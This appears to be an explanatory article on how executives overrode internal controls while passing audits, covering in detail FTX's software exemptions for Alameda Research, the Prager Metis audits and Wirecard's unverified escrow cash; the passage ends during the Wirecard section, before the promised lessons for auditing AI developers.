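# When leaders order controls bypassed and audits stay clean: FTX, Wirecard, Enron, Volkswagen and the lessons for auditing AI developers

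## What are internal controls, and what is an audit meant to catch?

Internal controls are the rules, procedures and software that limit what people in an organisation can do, or record what they did. In an external audit, an outside party examines the organisation's claims. Investors, customers and regulators rely on both. Controls should stop wrongdoing or leave a trace of it, and the audit should show whether the organisation's claims are true. At FTX, Wirecard, Enron and Volkswagen, people inside the company worked around a control for years while the company kept passing outside checks.

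The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026) that FTX, a crypto exchange, received clean audit reports in July 2021 and April 2022 even though its founder's trading firm could borrow almost without limit from it. Wirecard, a German payments company, passed its audits for years before it admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Enron, an American energy company, received clean opinions on its annual accounts up to 2001, the year it went bankrupt, while its finance chief ran partnerships that did deals with it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only while it ran.

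Poor checking explains some of this, and people still argue about how much. But the design of controls and audits also leaves them weak against the people at the top of the company.

### Why a control binds the clerk and not the director

A company might pay its suppliers in three steps. A clerk enters the invoice, a supervisor compares it with the order and approves it, and a bookkeeper checks the bank statement against the ledger at the end of the month. This is called separation of duties. Because no one person handles a transaction from start to finish, a clerk who invents a supplier will go undetected only if both the supervisor and the bookkeeper miss it.

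Now suppose the finance director wants to pay the invented supplier. The director appointed the supervisor, sets the clerk's pay and decides which payments need approval. The director can tell the clerk that the invoice is urgent and the paperwork will follow, or assure the supervisor that someone senior has already checked it. The director can also raise the approval threshold above the amount, or grant the supplier an exemption, meaning a setting or decision that frees one account, person, product or deal from a control that applies to the others. Afterwards the files may well hold an invoice, an approval and a matching bank statement. The control worked against the clerk because the supervisor was free to refuse, but it is harder for the supervisor to refuse the director who appointed them.

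In what auditors call management override, managers with authority over a control make it ineffective while it appears to work. *AS 2401* is the current American standard on fraud, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. It says that managers can order employees to carry out a fraud or ask for their help, and that the controls they override "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively".

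The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing a company's controls, defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that the chief executive and the finance chief design or supervise. The process is meant to make the accounts reliable, ensure that money moves only with authorisation, and prevent or promptly detect unauthorised use of the company's assets. It would therefore have to restrain the same executives who supervise it. The PCAOB concedes in a note to the definition that collusion or management override can defeat the process.

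Companies can add controls to guard against leaders overriding the others, such as extra checks on deals with insiders or closer oversight by the audit committee, the board members who monitor the accounts. Auditors of a company's controls have to evaluate these safeguards. Their strength depends on the board's independence, because if a founder controls the board, nobody above the founder can refuse a payment.

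### Three kinds of outside check

The most familiar outside check is the audit of the financial statements. An accounting firm examines the company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly "in all material respects", as the sample report in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* puts it. A firm with no reservations issues an unqualified, or clean, opinion. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself: ledgers, contracts, invoices and managers' answers to questions. The auditor examines a sample of it, and the PCAOB acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. Some evidence comes from outside, for example when a bank confirms a balance directly to the auditor. Such evidence, from a source the company's leaders do not control, is the hardest for a dishonest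 executive to fake.

Many listed American companies must also obtain a second audit opinion, on whether they maintained effective control over their financial reporting as of a particular date, usually the last day of the financial year. One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion. The PCAOB defines a material weakness as a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time. This work could expose a bypass, but it starts from management's own assessment of its controls, and the auditor may rely in part on tests by internal auditors and other employees if they are competent and objective enough. The auditor must do more of the testing itself where the risk is higher. Even so, every such report includes a warning that controls may fail to prevent or detect misstatements.

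In a product certification test, by contrast, a regulator, a laboratory or the manufacturer runs a specimen through a fixed procedure and compares the result with a limit. For a car, that traditionally means driving a set pattern of speeds on rollers while instruments analyse the exhaust. The manufacturer supplies the car, writes its software and knows the procedure in advance, so it may be able to manipulate the result, even though a physical measurement ought to be harder to manipulate than a ledger. A pass shows that the tested car met the limit under test conditions. The result extends to the same model on the road only if nothing in the car responds to the test.

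### Error, fraud and reasonable assurance

A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute, without giving a percentage. This assurance covers only material misstatements, those large or important enough to affect a sensible investor's decisions. Auditors usually set a monetary threshold for materiality and worry less about misstatements below it.

Senior managers are an exception to that habit, at least on paper. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) is the new fraud standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose rules more than 130 jurisdictions use. Its guidance ordinarily treats an otherwise insignificant fraud by senior management as material, whatever the amount, because the sum matters less than the doubt it casts on the people in charge of the controls.

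Misstatements come from error, which is unintentional, or from fraud, which is deliberate deception. The PCAOB warns that procedures that work well for finding errors may not find fraud. If 2 per cent of a company's invoices contain a mistake and the auditor picks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad invoice is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But if a manager has slipped a single false entry into a ledger of 100,000, a random sample of 100 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. The manager can also hide the fraud by forging the supporting papers and telling staff what to say.

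The IAASB accordingly says that auditors are more likely to miss a material fraud than a material error, and more likely to miss a fraud by management than one by employees. It also insists that none of this reduces the auditor's duty to obtain reasonable assurance or excuses settling for weak evidence. The PCAOB likewise accepts that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss a material fraud. The duty and these limits are only just compatible, and after a scandal auditors tend to quote the limits while investors quote the duty. In practice, auditors uncover only a minority of large frauds.

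### What auditors must do about override

Since managers can override controls in unpredictable ways, neither body lets the auditor skip checks because a management team seems honest. Both the current AS 2401 and the revised ISA 240 include three standard procedures. The revised ISA 240 takes effect for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so calendar-year companies will first be audited under it for their 2027 accounts. The UK's Financial Reporting Council has set the same starting date for its own version, *ISA (UK) 240*.

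Auditors must test journal entries, the postings that move amounts between accounts in the general ledger. Routine entries for sales or wages usually pass through the ordinary controls. Unusual ones may not, so a manager could use them to record false profit. Auditors therefore look for entries with odd features listed by the PCAOB, including seldom-used accounts, entries made by people who do not normally make them, round numbers, and postings at the end of the period with little explanation. The IAASB spells out that auditors also need evidence that the list of entries is complete, because they cannot select an entry for testing if the company left it off the list.

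Auditors do not always manage this. According to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a law firm's summary of PCAOB staff guidance, common failings included not testing whether the list of journal entries was complete. Some auditors set criteria for suspicious entries and then tested none of the entries that met them.

The next procedure concerns estimates. Accounts contain many of them, such as how many customers will never pay and how much warranty claims will cost. Managers can use estimates to hide a bad year because no document can prove an estimate false on the day it is made. The auditor therefore compares last year's estimates with what happened. Errors in both directions suggest ordinary uncertainty. If the errors all overstated profit, the auditor has to consider whether this year's estimates have the same bias.

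Finally, auditors must examine the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. Under AS 2401 that involves reading the underlying documents, checking whether the deal had proper authorisation, and assessing whether the other side could afford to keep its part of the bargain. The PCAOB gives a list of warning signs:

- the deal is more complicated than it needs to be;
- it involves a related party, meaning a person or firm tied to the company by ownership or control, so that the two do not deal at arm's length;
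- the company enters into it shortly before the end of the period and unwinds it shortly after;
- managers care more about how to account for it than about what it is for.

Anyone who has read about Enron will recognise most of these.

The revised ISA 240 adds some pressure around the three procedures. In a fact sheet, the IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the board attributes the revision partly to public scrutiny after several high-profile corporate failures. Auditors will have to understand the company's whistleblower programme, if it has one, and how managers deal with the allegations that come in. They must avoid designing tests that lean towards confirming what management has told them. They must also vary their procedures unpredictably, so that managers cannot prepare for them. (The makers of a product with a published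 test procedure have no such worry.)

All three procedures examine the books. The IAASB recognises that an override can also happen in software, for example by changing an application's logic or using shared logins to conceal activity. But it leaves auditors to judge whether they need override procedures beyond the standard three, which don't include reading source code. Those three procedures could probably miss a code change that leaves normal-looking entries in the ledger.

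### The letter from management

Near the end of an audit, the company's leaders sign a management representation letter, which confirms in writing what they have told the auditor. The sample letter in the PCAOB's rulebook has signature lines for the chief executive and the chief financial officer. They state that they know of no fraud or suspected fraud involving management or employees with significant roles in internal control, and of no allegations of fraud from employees, former employees, analysts, regulators or short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). They also state that the accounts properly record or disclose all dealings with related parties, and that there are no side agreements the auditor has not seen.

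An executive who has falsified the accounts is unlikely to hesitate to sign a false letter, and the two signatories are the people best placed to override the controls. The PCAOB has long held that such statements are evidence but "not a substitute" for audit procedures. Auditors need other evidence to support management's explanations on important matters, and the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* mentions confirmation from third parties and documents from independent sources. But a third party colluding with management may send a false confirmation.

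The letter is still useful, even though it cannot expose a fraud committed by the people who sign it. It prevents honest misunderstandings and makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody asked. A refusal to sign is also informative, and in an audit of controls the PCAOB requires auditors who cannot get the letter to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. If auditors find a fraud, the IAASB requires them to reconsider how far to trust management's earlier statements and the other evidence already in the file.

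### Ordered, tolerated or hidden

Leaders can order a bypass, tolerate it, or hide it afterwards. In the false supplier example, the finance director orders the bypass by telling the clerk to enter the invoice. The director tolerates a bypass if the supervisor has been approving invoices unread for months and the director hears of it but does nothing because the payments go out on time. Or the clerk and the supervisor may have been stealing together, and the director finds out only afterwards and keeps it from the auditor to avoid a scandal. In that case the director has hidden the bypass but had no part in it, though the next representation letter will contain a lie.

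Strictly speaking, management override means ordering a bypass, not tolerating or concealing one. The three also leave different evidence. An order has at least one recipient, who may talk. Toleration tends to leave an unanswered warning, such as a complaint or an internal audit report. Concealment leaves a gap between what the company's own files contain and what its leaders told the auditor. But an executive may tolerate a bypass for a year and then conceal it, and the surviving documents often do not show whether anyone also ordered it.

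## How did FTX exempt Alameda Research from its own safeguards?

FTX opened in May 2019 as an exchange where customers could trade crypto assets, often with borrowed money. Sam Bankman-Fried ran it and owned most of it. He also owned 90 per cent of Alameda Research, a trading firm he and Gary Wang had founded in 2017, which traded on FTX alongside other customers. Wang was FTX's chief technology officer, and Nishad Singh headed engineering at both companies. Wang and Singh wrote or supervised the software that controlled what each account could do, and both took direction from Bankman-Fried.

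This made the bypass easier than the false supplier payment described earlier, where a director has to pressure a supervisor each time. After the engineers changed the software, it allowed whatever Alameda did, so nobody had to override a control again.

Three civil complaints describe the changes. The SEC (2022) sued Bankman-Fried a month after FTX collapsed, and the SEC (2023) sued Singh the following February. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued Singh on the same day as the SEC, and its complaint, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nishad Singh* (2023), has the most detail about the code. Complaints contain allegations, not findings. But Wang, Singh and Caroline Ellison, who became co-chief executive of Alameda in October 2021, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and testified against Bankman-Fried at his 2023 trial, where the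 jury convicted him.

### How a margin exchange protects its customers

Trading on margin means borrowing to buy more than the trader could otherwise pay for. The borrower leaves collateral with the exchange. On FTX's spot market, the loans came from other customers who had offered their assets for lending. Those customers needed protection in case the borrower's bets lost money.

The simplest protection is a balance check, which blocks any trade or withdrawal that the account cannot cover. The exchange also sets a minimum for the borrower's own stake. If falling prices push the stake below that minimum, the software sells the borrower's assets until the account is safe again, which is called automatic liquidation. FTX told the CFTC that it recalculated each customer's margin every 30 seconds and would sell assets until the collateral was back above the required level.

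Suppose a customer deposits $20,000, borrows $80,000 and buys $100,000 of bitcoin. The customer's own stake is 20 per cent of the holdings, and the exchange requires at least 10 per cent (an invented figure). If bitcoin then falls by 12 per cent, the holdings are worth $88,000 and the stake shrinks to $8,000, or 9.1 per cent. The exchange's software sells about $8,000 of bitcoin to repay part of the loan. That leaves about $80,000 of bitcoin against about $72,000 of debt, which restores the stake to 10 per cent. The customer has lost $12,000, but the lenders have lost nothing because the software acted while the assets were still worth more than the debt.

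If the same position is in an exempt account, the software does nothing when bitcoin falls by 30 per cent. The holdings are now worth $70,000 against a debt of $80,000, so the lenders are $10,000 short. The account's owner then asks to withdraw $50,000. The exchange would refuse an ordinary account, but this one may go below zero, so the exchange sends the money, which can only come from other customers' deposits. The debt is now $130,000 and the shortfall is $60,000. Other customers still see the same balances as before, and nobody will notice the shortfall unless enough of them ask for their money at once.

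### Permission to go below zero

The first change removed the balance check. According to the CFTC, Singh created an "allow negative" setting in 2019, along with a related one for withdrawals. The setting seems to have begun innocently, as the SEC accepts that FTX first applied the code to accounts not used for trading, to record money owed to FTX. FTX executives later extended it to Alameda's trading accounts, which let Alameda complete transactions without the assets to pay for them.

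The CFTC attributes the extension to "other FTX executives" without naming them, while the SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried directed Wang and Singh to write the code in about August 2019 and to update it in about May 2020. Wang testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried had told him to give Alameda its special privileges. Trial evidence dated the 2019 change to July 31, slightly earlier than the SEC did. That same day, Bankman-Fried told a questioner on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.

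In its first complaint, the SEC alleged that Alameda was the only customer whose account could hold a negative balance. Eleven weeks later, when it sued Singh, it corrected this to Alameda and a small number of other accounts, but Bankman-Fried controlled them all, so the correction hardly helps him.

FTX's customers had no reason to suspect any of this. FTX promised them in its terms of service that they kept title to their digital assets and that none of those assets could be loaned to FTX. It also told investors in a document that it kept customers' assets separate from its own.

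### No liquidation

The SEC alleges that in about May and August 2020 Bankman-Fried directed engineers including Wang and Singh to exempt Alameda from automatic liquidation, and that no other customer had a complete exemption. According to the CFTC, the engineers hard-coded the exemption in several places, some of them redundant. In August Singh also wrote a feature that would send an alert when the software would otherwise have liquidated Alameda, so that Alameda could move in assets to cover the gap. When Singh told Wang about the alert, Wang answered that it was unlikely ever to go off.

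An alert is a much weaker control than a forced sale because it works only if somebody at Alameda has assets to move and chooses to move them. Otherwise, the position stays open.

FTX meanwhile promoted the safeguard as a selling point. Bankman-Fried told a committee of the US House of Representatives in December 2021 that the exchange applied "a robust, consistent risk framework". In June 2022, FTX staff described the liquidation software to one investor as a competitive edge, and that autumn the company told prospective investors that it had been running around the clock since launch. The software had been running, but it did not apply to Alameda, one of FTX's largest customers.

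Liquidation might not have saved FTX's customers even if Alameda had been subject to it. Much of Alameda's collateral consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself issued and gave to Alameda at no cost, and of other tokens connected with Bankman-Fried. FTX valued these tokens at the market price, but it and Alameda together owned most of them, and only a small part of the supply was in circulation. As the SEC points out, trying to sell Alameda's holdings would have driven the price down and raised too little to cover its debt. Bankman-Fried understood the problem. In October 2022, discussing the manipulation of a token on another platform, he wrote that large positions in illiquid tokens could distort prices, and he claimed that FTX's software guarded against this.

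### A limit too high to matter

FTX's software had a borrowing limit that capped how far an account could go below zero. The SEC alleges that Wang and Singh repeatedly raised Alameda's limit at Bankman-Fried's direction, until it passed $65 billion. No other customer had anything similar. FTX put the assets on all its platforms in 2021 at about $15 billion, so Alameda's limit was more than four times that total and no longer restrained its borrowing.

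Wang's testimony suggests that Alameda once had a more sensible limit, though only a verbal one. He told the jury that Bankman-Fried at first intended Alameda's debt to stay below the revenue FTX had earned. When Wang noticed that the debt had passed that level, Bankman-Fried told him to count Alameda's FTT as well. Outsiders could not have checked this rule, and Bankman-Fried, whom it was meant to restrain, could change it by talking to Wang.

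Alameda could also withdraw the borrowed money from FTX. This made the credit line much more dangerous than an ordinary trading facility, because an exchange cannot reach assets once they leave it. When crypto prices fell in May 2022, several of Alameda's outside lenders demanded repayment. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried told Ellison to draw on the credit line, and that billions of dollars in customers' money went to pay those lenders. He also directed her to hide the new debt in the balance sheets that Alameda showed them.

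In July 2022, Bankman-Fried told the *Wall Street Journal*, "There are no parties that have privileged access." That September, Ellison described FTX and Alameda as being at arm's length in a Bloomberg article. The same month, an investor preparing for a due diligence call asked FTX in writing how it dealt with Alameda, and FTX replied that Alameda ran "completely separate" from it apart from having the same majority owner.

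### The account with $8 billion missing

Alameda had a second way of getting customers' money, which predated any of the code. When FTX launched, it did not have suitable bank accounts, so it told customers to wire their dollars to accounts that belonged to Alameda. Some of these were in the name of North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary whose website, built by Singh, did not mention Alameda. Alameda staff credited each deposit on FTX's ledger by hand, so customers saw the right balance while Alameda had the money.

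FTX recorded what Alameda owed for these deposits in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com" ("fiat" is the crypto industry's word for government currency). Because the name did not mention Alameda, anyone reading the ledger could easily mistake the debt for an internal FTX item. Alameda paid no interest on the debt.

By mid-2022 the debt had reached about $8 billion, which the CFTC notes was more than FTX's total revenue since its founding. Singh and his engineers spent several months trying to determine which part of the money belonged to whom, and gave up partly because the records were too poor. While doing this, they moved Alameda's share to another account, and FTX's software promptly began charging Alameda interest. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried then ordered the share moved to an account that would not be charged interest, and Singh moved it.

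The $8 billion debt went into an account that Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's account". It was a sub-account of Alameda's, but unlike the others it had no Alameda email address, and the note attached to it read "FTX fiat old". The engineers carried over the permission to go below zero and the exemption from liquidation. Alameda's main account no longer showed the debt. The stated motive was to avoid interest, but the more serious effect was to make the debt harder for FTX's own staff to find.

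FTX's customers and investors were not told about the $8 billion. The lenders had seen quarterly balance sheets that included the debt, but Alameda combined it with its ordinary loans and did not say that FTX was the lender.

Singh's role shows how ordering, tolerating and hiding a bypass can be hard to separate in one person's conduct. He had written the negative-balance code for another purpose, and for a time he believed that Alameda could repay what it took. By about June 2022 he knew about the decision to pay Alameda's lenders with FTX's money. He testified that he confronted Bankman-Fried in September about the size of the debt. He stayed at FTX afterwards, and the SEC alleges that in September and October he withdrew about $6 million for himself, some of it for a house.

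### The market-maker defence

Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that Alameda needed unusual permissions because it was FTX's main market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other customers can always find someone to trade with. Bankman-Fried testified that he had asked Wang and Singh for some way to prevent a mistaken liquidation of Alameda, which could have been disastrous for the whole exchange, and that he had not known exactly how they coded it.

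The regulators' complaints support part of Bankman-Fried's story. A market maker may have to sell a token before acquiring any, which leaves its balance in that token temporarily negative. The CFTC describes Alameda doing this with rarely traded tokens. Alameda also handled conversions for customers who deposited dollars and withdrew a stablecoin (a token meant to hold the value of a dollar), or the reverse, which required access to FTX's online wallets. The CFTC accepts that some of Alameda's work required special permissions, and that Singh knew of business reasons for at least some of them. The SEC concedes that Wang and Singh did not originally write the code to let Alameda take customers' money. Singh's alert of August 2020 also fits Bankman-Fried's story fairly well.

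Alameda's role as a market maker does not explain how it used its permissions or why its limit was $65 billion. A market maker on FTX needs assets on the exchange, but Alameda withdrew other customers' deposits to repay its lenders, buy stakes in start-ups and make loans to executives. If the permissions were a normal part of market making, FTX could have disclosed them. Instead, Ellison told Bloomberg that Alameda did not "get any different treatment from other market makers", denying the special treatment that the defence later attributed to Alameda's market-making role.

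Still, the defence's account was partly true, and this matters to auditors because an exemption with a real business reason is easier to introduce and to explain to anyone who finds it. That reason may have been good in 2019 but unrelated to how Alameda used the exemption in 2022.

### Conviction and appeal

The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Kaplan gave him no credit for the chance that some victims might get money back, and said he had repeatedly lied under oath.

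Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have been repaid. A federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument on June 12, 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended anyone to lose money, because the fraud was complete once he moved customers' money to Alameda, even if he firmly believed he would return it.

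Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court for a new trial, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction To the US* (2026), which relays a CNN report. That request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

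### Two clean opinions from Prager Metis

FTX wanted its accounts audited because it planned to sell shares to the public and some of its private investors were asking for an audit. In late January 2021, Bankman-Fried was introduced to Francis Decker, a partner at Prager Metis, a New York accounting firm. Work began with a meeting on February 8, and FTX signed the engagement letter on February 17.

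Before accepting a client, Prager Metis was supposed to establish that it had the skills for the job. The SEC found in its 2026 order that Decker had not reasonably assessed whether it did. He did not know basic crypto industry terms or how a trading platform worked, and he did not learn about risks that the press had covered widely. The team he assembled was not competent to audit FTX either.

Prager Metis's first audit report, dated July 30, 2021, covered 2020 and part of 2019. Its second, dated April 2, 2022, covered 2021, and largely the same team produced it with the same deficiencies. Prager Metis gave a clean opinion in both reports and stated that it had followed generally accepted auditing standards. FTX gave the audited accounts to investors and also assured them in the share purchase contracts that the accounts were fairly presented. It raised about $1.8 billion from investors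 in total, some of it before the first report.

After FTX collapsed, managers at Prager Metis found that nobody had formally completed the file for either audit, though the deadline was 60 days after each report. Some working papers had no sign that Decker had reviewed them. Others still contained reviewers' questions, with no record of an answer. In November 2022, when FTX was already bankrupt, the firm told Decker to close the files.

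The SEC brought two cases over these audits. In September 2024 it charged Prager Metis with negligence-based fraud, alleging that the firm had falsely claimed to follow auditing standards. Prager Metis agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty, hire an independent consultant and accept restrictions on taking new audit clients, the SEC (2024) announced. (The headline figure of $1.95 million included a separate case about the firm's independence from other clients.) In April 2026 the SEC barred Decker from practising before it as an accountant, with the right to apply for reinstatement after two years. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested those findings.

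### What FTX hid and what the auditors did not ask

FTX's best-documented lie to its auditor concerned revenue. In late 2021 Bankman-Fried learned that FTX would earn about $950 million that year, and he wanted to announce more than $1 billion. The SEC alleges that he told Singh to transfer over $50 million from EcoSerum, another entity he controlled, and to backdate the transfers to look like regular payments throughout the year. Bankman-Fried signed a matching contract that entitled FTX to 25 per cent of certain token rewards as commission, a rate that Singh had calculated would be enough to fill the gap. Singh then gave the auditor false documents and lied about the purpose and timing of the payments.

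An auditor who was shown a contract, a series of payments and a senior engineer's explanation was deceived, and deserves some sympathy. But the auditor could still have noticed that the same man owned both the payer and the payee.

Other facts were hard to see even without a direct lie to an auditor. The name "fiat@ftx.com" concealed whose debt it was, and North Dimension's website concealed who owned the company. Bankman-Fried had also encouraged staff to use self-deleting messages, which left fewer written instructions to find. But the transfer to the "Korean" account cannot explain either clean opinion, because it took place around mid-2022, after the second report. It could have misled only the third audit, which Prager Metis started to plan that August.

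The SEC order against Decker does not describe any false document or lie that hid Alameda's borrowing from the auditors. The SEC found that they failed to understand how much Alameda was borrowing, and so never evaluated its ability to borrow almost without limit or considered what that meant for FTX's accounts. They had plenty of reasons to ask about the borrowing. Decker knew or should have known that the same two people had founded both companies, and until October 2021 Bankman-Fried was chief executive of both. Singh, whom the audit team met, held engineering posts at both. Alameda was plainly a related party, which auditing standards treat as a warning sign.

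Because FTX was private, the auditors did not have to give a separate opinion on its controls, but they did have to understand the controls that mattered to the financial statements. The SEC found that they did not do this either, although they could see that FTX's leaders had little business experience and ran the company informally. There is no sign that the auditors asked how Alameda's account differed from other customers'. If they had, FTX might have answered honestly, lied or given the market-maker story, and it is uncertain whether a competent team would have found the exemptions in the code.

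### Armanino and FTX US

FTX's American exchange, FTX US, was a separate company with its own auditor, the California accounting firm Armanino, which signed off on its accounts for 2020 and 2021. Much less is known about these audits because the SEC left FTX US's conduct out of its case against Bankman-Fried and its later actions against Singh and Decker. No order like the one against Decker describes what Armanino's team examined or missed. Armanino defended its work after the collapse and stopped auditing crypto companies in December 2022.

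John Ray, the restructuring specialist who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that he had substantial concerns about the audited accounts of both exchanges, especially the international one. His concerns are a reason to distrust the accounts, but they do not establish that Armanino was negligent. The two exchanges shared engineers. When FTX US executives wanted to know on November 7, 2022 whether their company was solvent, they asked Singh and Wang.

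### Nine days in November

A leaked balance sheet exposed the arrangement. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that the document listed $14.6 billion of Alameda's assets as of June 30, much of it in FTT. The report showed that a supposedly independent trading firm depended heavily on a token issued by its owner's exchange. Ellison replied on Twitter on November 6 that the balance sheet covered only part of the group and that Alameda had over $10 billion of other assets.

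On the same day, the chief executive of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT, then valued at more than $500 million. Ellison publicly offered to buy all of it at $22 a token, hoping to keep the price from collapsing. Customers began withdrawing money from FTX faster than the staff could handle. According to the CFTC, the executives knew by late on November 7 that FTX did not have enough to pay everyone. They also acknowledged among themselves that the shortage was not temporary, because Alameda had taken the money and could not return it. That day, Bankman-Fried publicly said that FTX was fine and did not invest its clients' assets. He later deleted the message.

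FTX stopped withdrawals on November 8, and FTT lost about 80 per cent of its value. Binance signed a non-binding agreement to buy FTX but backed out a day later, citing press reports about mishandled customer funds and its own examination of the company. Bankman-Fried sent other potential rescuers a balance sheet with an entry of minus $8 billion. The entry, which he described as a "hidden, poorly internally labeled" account, was the debt FTX had recorded under "fiat@ftx.com".

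FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Six days later Ray told the court that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of its liquidation rules.

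## How did Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion pass its audits?

While FTX concealed a debt, Wirecard reported cash that probably never existed, supposedly held in bank accounts run by a trustee. Cash should be one of the easiest assets to audit, because the bank knows the balance and normally has no reason to lie about it. Yet Wirecard's auditor, EY, gave clean opinions on the group accounts for every year from 2014 to 2018, according to a Munich ruling published by Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025).

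Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments, mostly for online shops. Markus Braun was chief executive from 2002, and Jan Marsalek was chief operating officer, with particular responsibility for Asia. In September 2018 the company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

### Following one euro

When a customer pays a shop by card, a company called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. Acquirers need a licence. Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, it sent its merchants to partner firms that worked with licensed banks and owed Wirecard a commission. It called this third-party acquiring.

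Three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, supposedly handled most of this business. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019, citing an internal spreadsheet, that they had contributed just over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95 per cent of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) quotes the newspaper's figures for the largest partner, which supposedly processed €4.2 billion of payments in 2016 and brought Wirecard €265 million of revenue, or one euro for about every €16 of payments.

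Shoppers in Asia supposedly spent €16 with a merchant whom Wirecard had introduced to the partner. The partner then supposedly processed the payments on its own computers and sent Wirecard a statement showing that it owed one euro. Wirecard recorded the euro as revenue.

The partner then supposedly paid the euro into an escrow account, which a trustee held for Wirecard's benefit, instead of wiring it to Wirecard's bank as an ordinary business partner would have. The stated purpose of the account was to cover refunds if a merchant went bust and its customers demanded their money back. The trustee confirmed that it held the euro, and Wirecard counted it as cash.

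Every document along this route came from Wirecard, a partner or the trustee. The only outsiders were the merchants and their customers at one end and the trustee's bank at the other. An auditor who contacted neither end could establish that the documents agreed with each other, but not that anyone had bought anything. Because Wirecard's own bank never received the money, the bookkeeper also couldn't verify it through a simple internal control, the monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement.

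### What a bank confirmation is for

The standard way for auditors to check a bank balance is to ask the bank directly. The client signs a form allowing the bank to answer. The auditor finds the bank's address independently and sends the request itself, asking for the balance and any loans or restrictions on the account. The bank is asked to reply straight to the auditor's office. If the reply differs from the ledger, the auditor investigates.

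The procedure works because the client never handles the bank's reply. A bank statement forwarded by the client's finance department may show the same number, but the department could have forged the statement.

A trustee makes this a little harder because the account is in the trustee's name, so the bank also needs the trustee's permission. An auditor might be tempted to accept the trustee's own letter instead. But a trustee who really holds the money has little reason to refuse permission, so a refusal would be a warning.

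In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY, in its audits for 2016 to 2018, had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of checking directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the trustee supposedly kept the cash. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but two published documents fit their account. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) lists the evidence the company had supplied for those years, which includes balance confirmations from partners and trustees but none from a bank. KPMG also failed to obtain any bank confirmation of the trust accounts for those years. If EY had collected such confirmations, somebody could presumably have sent KPMG copies.

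Singapore prosecutors charged the trustee firm's director in 2020 with falsifying letters about the balances.

### KPMG's six months

The *Financial Times* began publishing allegations about Wirecard's Singapore office on January 30, 2019. In response, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. EY examined the Singapore allegations with its own forensic specialists and still passed the 2018 accounts.

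In October 2019 the newspaper published documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees management in a German company, then hired KPMG, a rival of EY, to conduct a special investigation. KPMG confirmed the assignment on October 31 and reported on April 27, 2020. Unlike an annual auditor, it set out to trace transactions from start to finish, and it soon found that the documents it needed were missing.

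| Step | What KPMG needed for 2016–2018 | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper's payment | Transaction data and proof of settlement | Screenshots of transaction volumes |
| The merchant | Contracts between partners and merchants | Contracts between Wirecard and the partners |
| The commission | Evidence covering the whole chain of payments | Partners' statements, and their balance confirmations to EY |
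| The cash | Account statements and bank confirmations for the trust accounts | Neither |

Wirecard delivered some documents months after KPMG had asked for them and never delivered others. It also repeatedly postponed interviews with important employees. Nearly everything it delivered was an electronic copy, which KPMG could not authenticate. Wirecard told KPMG that nobody took minutes at management board meetings, which was highly unusual for a DAX company. KPMG eventually wrote to the supervisory board to complain about the delays.

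Braun and his colleagues on the management board signed a representation letter about the escrow accounts in March 2020. KPMG also asked for a final letter covering the whole investigation but had not received it when the work ended.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. It blamed weaknesses in Wirecard's organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. That unwillingness was alarming because the partners supposedly earned their living from this business, which was worth hundreds of millions of euros a year to Wirecard, yet they would not help Wirecard prove it was real.

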